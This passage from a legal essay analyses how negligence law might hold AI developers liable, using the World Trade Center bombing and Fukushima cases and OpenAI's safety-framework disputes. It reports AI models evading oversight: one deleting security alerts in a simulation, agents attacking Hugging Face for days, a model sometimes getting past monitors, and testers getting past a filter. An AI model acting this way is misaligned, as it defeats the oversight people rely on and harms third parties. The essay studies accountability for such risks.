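Lawyers sometimes distinguish general foreseeability, which concerns a whole category of harm, from specific foreseeability, which concerns a particular danger in a particular place or product. General foreseeability may be enough to establish a duty and to bring an attack within section 29. It is less useful for proving breach, because the jury must also decide what the developer should have done about the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a "nebulous and pliable concept" and note that courts may call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

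### From a general warning to a single account

Suppose a man with no scientific training uses a model in December to grow a dangerous bacterium and releases it in a railway station. The victims' lawyers find several documents from earlier that year.

In January the developer had written that AI models might someday help attackers make biological weapons. This shows that the company had considered this general kind of harm, so it could not easily describe the attack as a freak event. But it had not yet released the model the attacker used, and the only precautions its statement suggested were building such models more slowly or not at all. The developer would add that its rivals had issued the same warning, and that the warning was about the technology in general rather than a particular product.

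In March the developer released the model, writing that it "cannot rule out" that the model gives novices meaningful help. The developer would call this a precaution rather than an admission, and it would be right about uplift, since the sentence does not show that the model helped anybody. Notice does not require that proof, because being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason for caution, as it is for someone holding a gun that might be loaded.

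A published warning's value as evidence depends on why the developer issued it. If the model had scored close to experts on several tests, the company knew of a real risk. If the company issues the same warning about every model because no test can prove a danger absent, the warning is almost no evidence about this particular model. A court would therefore need to look at the test results as well as the wording.

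By May the developer had finished a larger study, which found that the model does give novices real help with growing bacteria. This gives the plaintiffs evidence about the product itself, which supports causation as well as notice. The developer would answer that it ran the study with the safeguards off, and that growing bacteria is only one stage in making a weapon. It would also argue that adding a filter was a sensible response to the finding, and the parties would then dispute whether the filter was good enough.

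In July outside testers told the developer that they had got past the filter. If the developer then did nothing, it did so knowing that its main precaution had a gap and roughly what it needed to repair. If the attacker later used a different trick, the developer would argue that the testers had not warned it about that one. The difference would probably not take the attack outside section 29, because the risk was that somebody would get past the filter. The claim could still fail on factual causation if repairing the gap the testers found would not have stopped the attacker's trick.

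In November an automated monitor flagged the attacker's account, and an employee noted that the user seemed to be trying to grow a dangerous organism. The company now had notice of a particular person and his apparent plan, with time to act. Its best defence would be that the flag meant little until somebody read it, and that the employee read it too late. The monitor might have flagged 50,000 accounts that month, nearly all belonging to students, and the employee might have read this flag only an hour before the attack.

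More specific warnings also tend to call for cheaper precautions. In January the developer could have avoided the risk only by giving up a product worth billions, whereas in November it could have suspended one account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspension would have cost $200 in lost fees and an attack would cause $1 billion in harm. If there was even a one in a million chance that the suspension would prevent an attack, it would lower the expected loss by

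0.000001 × $1 billion = $1,000

Under Learned Hand's formula, the company should have suspended the account even though the user was almost certainly harmless.

### The World Trade Center bombing

Courts have decided a case in which the defendant's own files had described the attack years before it happened. On February 26, 1993, terrorists drove a rented van carrying a bomb into the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, parked it on a ramp, lit a ten-minute fuse and left. The explosion killed six people, injured hundreds and blew a crater six storeys deep. In all, 648 plaintiffs sued the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that owned the complex.

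The agency had known about the weakness since at least 1984, when its executive director told colleagues that Scotland Yard was "appalled" to hear of public parking under the towers. In July 1985 a security consultant, Charles Schnabolk, told the agency that an attempted bombing was "probable" and that the complex was highly vulnerable through its parking lot. That November the agency's Office of Special Planning described how a driver could leave a vehicle with a time bomb in the public parking area and walk away unnoticed. The office recommended ending public parking and, in case managers refused, suggested compromises such as staffed entrances and random searches. The agency kept public parking. The next year another firm imagined a small delivery truck, loaded with several hundred pounds of explosive, on one of the access ramps.

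In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority negligent and assigned 68% of the fault to it and 32% to the terrorists. In New York, a defendant with half the fault or less can often limit what it pays for pain and suffering to its own share. The agency lost that protection because its share was more than half.

On appeal, the agency argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that an attack was likely, because nothing similar had ever happened at the complex. It did not claim that the bombing was legally unforeseeable. In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.* (2008), an intermediate appeal court unanimously rejected the agency's argument. Presiding Justice Lippman wrote that the law requires "notice, not history". He reasoned that where the possible harm is immense and the precaution relatively cheap, an owner must act on a risk that is real rather than purely hypothetical, even if the attack is unlikely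 ever to happen.

There was good evidence that precautions were affordable. Only 400 of the 2,000 underground spaces were open to the public, and a former executive director testified that the lost revenue would have been "inconsequential". An expert named several other large buildings whose owners had restricted or refused public parking on his advice.

This reasoning would help the victims of a new kind of AI catastrophe, because they would have no earlier cases to point to. Other courts require more. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the Supreme Court of California held that a shopping centre had to hire guards only if violent crime there was highly foreseeable, and said plaintiffs could rarely prove this without evidence of similar earlier crimes. A developer in California would argue that costly safeguards against a biological attack require the same degree of foreseeability.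 That argument would be weaker after a cyberattack by AI agents, because the attack on Hugging Face is an earlier incident of that kind.

The Port Authority also wanted to prove that the bombers would have carried out a similar attack anyway, perhaps at another time or place. Lippman replied that this would not help the agency unless the same explosion would have happened despite the precautions. An AI developer might argue that even if it had blocked the attacker, the attacker would have used a rival's model. Under Lippman's approach, the developer would need evidence that this attacker could and would have switched, and that the same people would have been hurt.

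The court upheld the 68% because the bombers had exploited the weakness that the agency's advisers had described. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a subway clerk fell asleep and failed to call for help for a passenger under attack. In that case, the crime did not depend on the clerk's carelessness, which was one employee's lapse rather than a decision by top management.

New York's highest court reversed the result by four votes to three in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig.* (2011). Judge Jones wrote for the majority that the agency had been making decisions about police protection, for which a public body is immune from liability. He feared that liability would discourage agencies from investigating threats. The majority expressed no opinion on the other issues, including foreseeability, but the three dissenters thought the jury had enough evidence to find the bombing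 foreseeable.

One victim, Linda Nash, kept her $5.2 million judgment because the Port Authority had chosen not to appeal her case to New York's highest court. In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.* (2015), Justice Manzanet-Daniels refused to release the agency from the judgment.

A private AI developer could not claim the Port Authority's immunity. The 2008 opinion might therefore persuade a court in an AI case, although the reversal weakened its authority. But Jones also described evidence that makes the agency's choice look more reasonable. In the same November 1985 report, the Office of Special Planning called a car bombing in the garage "low risk". In 1991 another consulting firm rated the vulnerability of parts of the complex on a scale from 0 to 350, and gave the public concourse 350, the plaza 245 and the garage 7.

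According to a footnote in Jones's opinion, "vulnerability" in the 1985 report meant how much damage a bomb would do, not how likely anyone was to plant one. System cards could cause the same confusion. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon does not measure how many novices will try. A developer that had estimated how many would try, and found the number very small, would want the jury to hear it. Under Lippman's reasoning, a small number might still not justify leaving out a cheap safeguard.

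### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an even more exact forecast. In 2002 a Japanese government body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the country's coast. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2008 a TEPCO unit used that assessment to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of up to 15 metres into the plant, and three reactors melted down.

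Forty-eight shareholders sued former TEPCO executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, which Fortune (2022) put at $97 billion. More than half was to compensate victims, and the rest was for cleaning up contamination and decommissioning the reactors.

The court thought the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable, so the executives had to act on it. The court also identified an affordable precaution. *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (The Asahi Shimbun, 2022) reports its finding that TEPCO could have made important rooms watertight in about two years. TEPCO had already done this in parts of the plant, and other utilities had done it at theirs.

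The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on June 6, 2025. Presiding Judge Toshikazu Kino accepted that TEPCO should have respected the 2002 assessment. But the court decided that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" requiring immediate safety measures (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). It said it could not find that the executives "had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to Japan's Supreme Court, which does not appear to have decided the case by early December 2026.

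The criminal cases also failed. Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to prosecute three executives for professional negligence. The alleged victims included 44 hospital patients who died after an emergency evacuation. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, gives the history in its *News Watch*. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three men in September 2019, doubting that the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. One of the men had died by the time the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of the other two on March 5, 2025.

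TEPCO itself has continued to pay, because Japanese law makes a reactor's operator compensate victims without proof of fault. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reported a settlement in August 2026. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reported that on September 2 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees, who had sought 2.9 billion. The court rejected their claim against the government, finding that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident, in line with a 2022 Supreme Court ruling. On October 28 a Tokyo court awarded 212 residents a total of 63 million yen, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026).

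### Why an exact forecast was not enough

The Port Authority and TEPCO's executives both avoided most of the liability, but a court found the disaster unforeseeable only in the executives' case. Although their forecast was more precise, down to a tenth of a metre, it depended on a disputed assumption about where a great earthquake could occur. If that assumption was wrong, the calculation was no warning. The danger in the New York garage was visible without any theory, because anyone could drive in and look around, as the bombers did.

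The courts also considered different precautions. The Tokyo District Court weighed the danger against the cost of making rooms watertight, while the High Court, according to CNIC, considered how halting the plant would affect electricity supplies and prices. A forecast may be strong enough to justify watertight rooms but not a shutdown. The New York jury had to weigh the risk of a bombing only against the loss of some parking spaces and the cost of a few guards.

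The legal settings differed too. The shareholders wanted individual executives to compensate the company, and the prosecutors had to meet the stricter criminal standard. The bombing victims asked a jury to hold a landlord liable for their injuries.

An AI developer would compare its capability tests to TEPCO's estimate, because a model's score on a virology quiz can be precise while experts disagree about whether answering such questions helps anyone make a weapon. A report that testers got past a safeguard is more like the open garage. The testers have already done what an attacker would do, so the developer would find it harder to call the danger theoretical. Plaintiffs would also do better to argue that the developer should have taken a modest precaution, such as repairing a filter, than that it should have withdrawn the model.

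### The date of the knowledge

A warning proves notice only if the defendant had it, or should have had it, in time to act. Hurwitz and Lu report that in *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the electrical industry knew a year earlier.

A system card published in September would not by itself prove what the developer knew during an attack in August. But the developer must have run the tests it describes in the card before writing about them, and its logs and emails would show when staff saw the results. The plaintiffs would use the card mainly to decide which documents to demand.

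Courts may also need to determine when a company received information from outsiders. In *Deborah Johnson v. Edward Orton, Jr. Ceramic Foundation*, an asbestos case against a ceramics company, the parties disagreed about whether the company had received a supplier's data sheet before 1981. An AI developer can expect similar disputes over emails from safety researchers, especially emails sent to an address that nobody checked. Investigators' reports on earlier accidents can also help show that a company had notice of a danger. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment Group* (2020), in which a federal appeals court treated workplace-safety reports about earlier incidents as relevant to notice.

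The relevant date also depends on how the developer offers its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or suspend an account at any time, so what it learns between release and the attack still counts. If a company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies, so the parties would argue mainly about what it knew or should have known before publication.

An old warning can also count as an organisation's knowledge. When the bomb went off in 1993, neither the Port Authority's executive director nor the director of the World Trade Center had heard of the reports from the 1980s. This did not help the agency before the jury or in the 2008 appeal, because the agency itself had received the warnings. Likewise, an AI developer whose safety team had left would still have to answer for what the team had reported.

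### When knowledge leads to punishment

In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. Malice includes despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The plaintiff must therefore show that the developer was aware of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it, not just that it should have known.

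In the railway station example, the January warning would fall far short of this standard. The May finding would not meet it either if the developer had responded with a filter it believed would work. The July report could meet it if the company's leaders read that the filter had failed and left it unrepaired to save money. A developer that discloses a danger and spends heavily on reducing it may still have been careless, but would be hard to describe as indifferent.

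To win punitive damages against a Californian corporation for an employee's conduct, the plaintiff must generally also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it or knew in advance that the employee was unfit. One reviewer's failure to act on the November flag would probably not qualify, and would resemble the sleeping subway clerk's lapse. A decision to release a model is different, because senior managers usually make it after reading a summary of the tests. A plaintiff could also use the procedures that a developer describes as evidence of careful governance to identify which of its leaders knew about the danger.

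Lippman wrote that the Port Authority's top managers had deliberately rejected every precaution their advisers recommended, and that their recorded reasons prominently included reluctance to give up parking revenue. Similar evidence against a private company could support a claim for punitive damages. The company would respond with an account like the 2011 majority's, in which officials weighed several reports and put their guards where they thought the danger was greatest.

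The US Constitution limits the punitive damages a plaintiff could win. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and that when the compensation is already substantial, an equal amount may be the most a court can allow. If a disaster led to $20 billion in compensation, punitive damages might therefore add as much as another $20 billion, provided the developer could still pay.

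## Does breaking a self-written framework show a lack of care?

A developer can foresee an attack, take every precaution a reasonable company would take, and still fail to stop it. Victims who have proved notice must therefore also prove breach, and a promise that the developer didn't keep is an obvious place to start. Whether the broken promise helps them depends on five questions:

1. Had the developer made a firm commitment?
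2. Did it break that commitment?
3. Was the commitment aimed at the kind of harm that occurred?
4. Would a reasonable developer have taken the same precaution without promising it?
5. Would keeping the commitment have prevented the harm?

The victims do not always need a yes to the first three questions. If an expert persuades the jury that reasonable care required a filter, it does not matter whether the developer had promised one. But to win a negligence case, they must show that reasonable care required something the developer failed to do, and that doing it would have prevented the harm.

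A broken promise helps more with the fourth question in some states than in others. A California jury may give it considerable weight under *Dillenbeck*, while in Florida the victims also need other evidence.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute over whether a developer followed its framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute shows how hard it can be to establish what a developer promised, but it has not tested causation or damage because nobody has linked the model to a catastrophe.

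GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For models at that level, a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says to "require" safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, and internal deployment means use by the company's own staff. OpenAI worried that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the sandboxes and monitors the company uses to control it.

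The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. It said this also violated SB 53, a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the document (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

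OpenAI had given its own interpretation on the day of the release, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a complete cyberattack. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

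The framework gives OpenAI some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Under a second table, a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category needs a report on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could argue that this rule would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High cyber rating alone required misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project could answer that the rule still has a purpose in biology, where a High rating alone does not require them.

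At least one outsider had noticed the problem ten months earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of a High cyber rating. In a footnote, its author tried to work out the role of long-range autonomy and called the result confusing. The post is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to release its model. But if OpenAI staff had read it, a plaintiff could ask why the company left the wording unchanged until the day the rule first mattered.

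Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework is not a contract with the public. In a negligence case, the judge would probably let both sides argue about the meaning and let the jury decide how much the promise proved.

The model's autonomy matters under both interpretations. The framework lists several arguments that OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Even on the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI might have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. But it would have had to set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, including any notable limitations, and its Safety Advisory Group would have had to decide whether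 that evidence was good enough. On OpenAI's interpretation, it did not need the report because it believed the model lacked autonomy.

### How good the evidence of limited autonomy was

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its spokesperson said that experts inside the company, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the results. The security company Irregular also found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks.

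The same card also reports less reassuring results. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. In one of OpenAI's simulations, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them.

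Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. However, Apollo had told the model to sabotage the research and used short tasks, and it found that the model rarely acted deceptively.

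A plaintiff could point out that OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but did not take the same precaution with long-range autonomy, which it also could not measure well. OpenAI could reply that the cyber tests had crossed its warning thresholds, while the evidence on autonomy had not persuaded its experts.

If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI would struggle to show that its monitoring was good enough. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. According to the card, this would not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI had committed to the safeguards.

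No court or regulator appears to have decided the question by early December 2026. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The same promise after the Hugging Face attack

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said afterwards that the models clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, Fortune, July 25, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI could no longer rely on its February interpretation.

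The promise addressed the right danger, since the framework describes models that could bypass sandboxing and monitoring. OpenAI's best reply might be that a cybersecurity test is not "large-scale internal deployment". A plaintiff would answer that it makes little sense to require safeguards when employees use a dangerous model for work but not when hundreds of its agents are practising attacks.

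Whether a reasonable developer would have watched those agents more closely does not depend on the meaning of "deployment". A jury could compare the cost of closer monitoring with the damage the agents might do if they escaped, and might decide that OpenAI should have monitored them more closely even if the framework did not require it. The victims would then have to prove that closer monitoring would have prevented at least some of their harm. A monitor that reviewed logs the next morning could not have prevented the first break-in, but it might have shortened the attack, which lasted more than two days. A monitor that could interrupt the agents immediately might have stopped the attack.

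OpenAI's February statement about the weakness of its monitoring could be more useful to the victims than the disputed promise. It shows that OpenAI knew, five months before the attack, that reviewing activity afterwards did not prevent harm. But OpenAI may have changed its system by July, so the victims would also need records of what was running that weekend.

Critics also alleged that OpenAI had broken a stronger promise. Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Johnston thought the models met the definition of Critical on a plain reading. But he acknowledged that the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been serious enough. OpenAI did not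 tell Fortune whether it thought the models had met the definition, but said it was conducting a review.

Victims of the July attack would find it hard to use this promise, even if the models were Critical. The critics' main evidence that they were is the attack itself, and a halt after it would have come too late. The victims would need earlier test results that showed the same ability or led OpenAI to forecast it. A forecast matters because the framework also calls for extra safeguards when the company expects a model to become Critical. Someone injured in a later attack would have a stronger argument, because OpenAI would already have known what its agents did in July.

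OpenAI later paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and said that tightening security for testing and training had required "substantial engineering work" (Fortune, 2026). The pause is evidence that OpenAI kept a promise, and it would help the company show that it takes the framework seriously. In a case about an earlier model, a plaintiff could use the pause to show that pausing was feasible, although the rule on later safety measures might limit this if the pause came after the injury.

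### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a different complaint. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had described the tiers in May, in the framework it wrote to comply with the new laws. It set out three tiers each for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had instead published ratings for both models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident it had complied.

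OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves room for argument about how firm the commitment was. OpenAI writes that it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". These passages explain how it assesses a model, so a promise to publish the result would have to come from elsewhere in the document, such as its section on reporting. But OpenAI also writes that it reviews the tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that it should have assigned them internally.

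Failing to publish a tier and failing to assess the risk would have different consequences in a negligence case. Suppose an agent running on Astra escaped and damaged a hospital's computers. Printing "Tier 2" in the system card could have prevented the damage only if someone, such as the hospital, would have read it and acted differently. But if OpenAI had never assessed the risk, the hospital could argue that a proper assessment would have led to stronger controls.

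The hospital could use other parts of the system card to support that argument. Under OpenAI's definition, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The Astra card says that the model could sometimes get past internal monitors when OpenAI told it to. This does not prove that Astra was in Tier 2, because that tier requires reliable evasion, but it gives the hospital a good reason to demand any assessment OpenAI made.

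### When a promise asks for more than reasonable care

Learned Hand's formula shows why a broken promise may or may not amount to negligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer promised a safeguard costing $20 million and then left it out. The safeguard was meant to make a $50 billion disaster less likely. If it would have cut the probability by 0.06 percentage points, it would have reduced the expected loss by

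0.0006 × $50 billion = $30 million

That is $10 million more than it cost, so leaving it out looks careless. But if it would have cut the probability by only 0.02 percentage points, the saving would have been

0.0002 × $50 billion = $10 million

In that case the developer promised to spend twice what the safeguard was worth. Breaking the promise might embarrass the company or deceive its customers, but it would not be negligent under the formula. The dividing line is 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, and the promise could have the same wording on either side of it.

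No laboratory test can measure such a small difference in the probability of a disaster. A developer could learn how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, but to estimate that difference it would also need to know how many people will try to cause a disaster, how many of them will use its model, and how many would succeed without it. Experts could easily reach estimates on opposite sides of the line, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

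The size of the disaster matters just as much. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the disaster in the example cost $200 billion instead of $50 billion, even the smaller reduction in probability would cut the expected harm by $40 million, and leaving out the safeguard would look careless again. A plaintiff would want the jury to use the developer's own description of the harm it feared.

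The developer would want the jury to count the full burden of the safeguard, including the useful work it prevents. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that, on a deliberately difficult test, only 24.1% of the answers its cyber monitor flagged were of the dangerous kinds it was meant to catch. Many of the others might have helped security staff find and repair flaws. If the monitor blocks those too, its burden includes more than its running expenses, and by slowing defenders it could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

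Safety frameworks seldom state the probabilities that the formula needs. The test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it puts no number on "sufficiently". One complaint in the LessWrong post is that the High threshold in biology does not specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that companies generally do not quantify how much risk they will accept.

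The companies may already have some of the missing numbers. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If those estimates are numerical, a court could order OpenAI to disclose them, and an expert could put them into Hand's formula. The result might favour either side. A low estimate could show that a promised safeguard was not worth its cost, although Viscusi's experiments suggest that jurors may punish a company for making that calculation.

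Without usable numbers, the jury has to rely on rougher evidence. It might ask whether the safeguard was cheap compared with the developer's revenue, whether engineers had objected to leaving it out, and whether the developer had already built it. The last point could be decisive, because never building a $20 million monitor saves $20 million, while switching off a finished one for a weekend saves almost nothing. Even a tiny reduction in the risk would then have justified leaving it on.

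### Whether the frameworks amount to an industry custom

Victims could avoid some of these calculations by showing that other developers took the precaution. Such a custom would also supply the outside standard that was missing in the Florida tyre case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and dates the first to September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR counts twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere.

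The frameworks are written by different companies, but much of their content overlaps. They describe how each company will test models for severe risks, protect them from theft, add safeguards before release, and hold itself accountable. The companies have also borrowed from one another. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track.

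This is fairly good evidence that the leading developers consider it normal to test for dangerous abilities. It would help a plaintiff suing a company that had done no testing. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six companies that had agreed to publish a framework but had not yet done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

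Safety frameworks that share general headings also do not establish a custom of using a particular safeguard. Twelve companies may all promise "deployment safeguards" while only three screen every answer about viruses. A plaintiff whose case depends on a missing virus filter would have to show how many comparable developers use one and that their filters work in roughly the same way.

A custom also depends on what companies do, and the evidence on whether they keep their promises is mixed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government had negotiated in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

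These scores measure what companies had publicly disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but wrote nothing about it would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The low average therefore does not prove that most companies broke the promise. But a plaintiff could not prove a custom of strong security from public documents alone, and would need evidence from inside several companies, which rivals might resist handing over.

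Stelling and colleagues scored the content of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The twelve companies received between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found in the other frameworks could reach 52%. The scores do not measure negligence, because reasonable care may not require everything on the list, and some of the criteria may not suit AI. But the gap between 35% and 52% is useful to plaintiffs because it suggests that even the highest-scoring company could have adopted precautions that another developer had already put in writing.

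### One strict developer, or an industry of lax ones

When one developer promises more than its rivals, industry custom helps it defend a lapse. Suppose it promises to run a monitor that can stop its internal agents immediately, while its rivals only review logs the next day. If the monitor fails during an attack, the developer can argue that even then it was about as careful as its rivals. In New York, it could also ask the judge to exclude the promise from evidence because the promise went beyond what reasonable care requires.

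The strict developer's rivals might face more legal risk than it does, because it has shown that the monitor is feasible and roughly what it costs. After *The T.J. Hooper*, a lax developer would need to do more than show that most companies also went without the monitor. It could, for example, offer evidence that the monitor would not work with its systems or would have cost it far more.

If every developer reviews its logs only the next day, that is still some evidence that the practice is reasonable. The weight of this evidence depends on how the practice arose. A court has reason to respect the judgment of many companies that have each found by experience that a precaution is not worth its cost, but less reason if each company went without the precaution because its competitors did. OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets it relax its requirements when a rival is laxer. If several developers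 relied on clauses like this, their safeguards could all become weaker without anyone deciding that the weaker ones were adequate.

Developers' own statements can also undermine a defence based on lax industry custom. If other developers agreed with OpenAI that monitoring after the fact was too weak for a Safeguards Report but kept relying on it, a plaintiff could show that developers across the industry knew their usual practice was weak. The defence would be stronger if a court judged developers as it judges doctors, by the accepted practice of their profession. Even then, developers would have to show that they had accepted the practice because they thought it was sound, not just because it was cheaper or quicker.

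### When a developer deletes a promise before the harm

OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" that it expects to keep updating. Developers need this flexibility because a safeguard that made sense for one model may be useless for the next. But a change can also remove a promise that would have embarrassed the company in court.

The LessWrong post gives two possible examples from OpenAI's 2025 revision. In the earlier framework, OpenAI promised independent third-party audits of its evaluations, which the post says it never arranged. The 2025 version provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible. OpenAI had also promised to test models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. According to the post, it withdrew this promise without highlighting it among the changes. The new version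 still mentions fine-tuning as a way to test a model, particularly if the company plans to release the weights.

Suppose a developer deletes a promise to fine-tune its models for biology tests, and six months later an attacker uses a new model to make a weapon. The developer has not broken its framework, because the promise was no longer in force. The victims would have to argue that reasonable care required the test anyway. The old version would still help them, since it shows that the developer knew about the test and once thought it practical. They would also have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to add a safeguard that would have stopped the attacker.

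The developer's reasons for the change would then matter. If its records show that fine-tuning had never changed a test result, or that it had found a better method, the deletion looks like an ordinary revision based on experience. But the deletion could support a finding of negligence if the records show that the test would have delayed a release, or that a lawyer wanted to remove a promise the company was not keeping. A developer that kept no record of its reasons would have to rely on its witnesses' memories.

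If a developer keeps running a test after removing it from its framework, victims cannot complain that it stopped testing. If it stopped the test a year before removing the promise, someone injured during that year could still rely on the version then in force, because a later revision cannot change what the developer had promised on the day of the harm. For the same reason, OpenAI's plan to clarify what it meant in future versions of its framework would not settle what the 2025 wording required when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

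Customers who relied on the old promise may have a separate argument under the rule on voluntary undertakings. If a hospital dropped its own security checks because the developer had promised to run a monitor, deleting a sentence from page 20 of the framework would probably not be enough warning that the developer was about to switch the monitor off. An email a month in advance might have given the hospital time to restore its checks.

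A developer that weakens its framework after an attack probably could not use Rule 407 to keep the change from the jury, because removing a safeguard would not have made the attack less likely. The change might still have little value as evidence, because a company's later decision does not show what reasonable care required at the time of the attack.

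## Have new laws turned voluntary promises into legal duties?

California now requires the largest AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. They must also publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Before 2026, no US state required developers to explain why they had deleted a promise from their frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the state laws, so victims of a catastrophe would have to use these laws indirectly, as part of a negligence case.

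### What California requires

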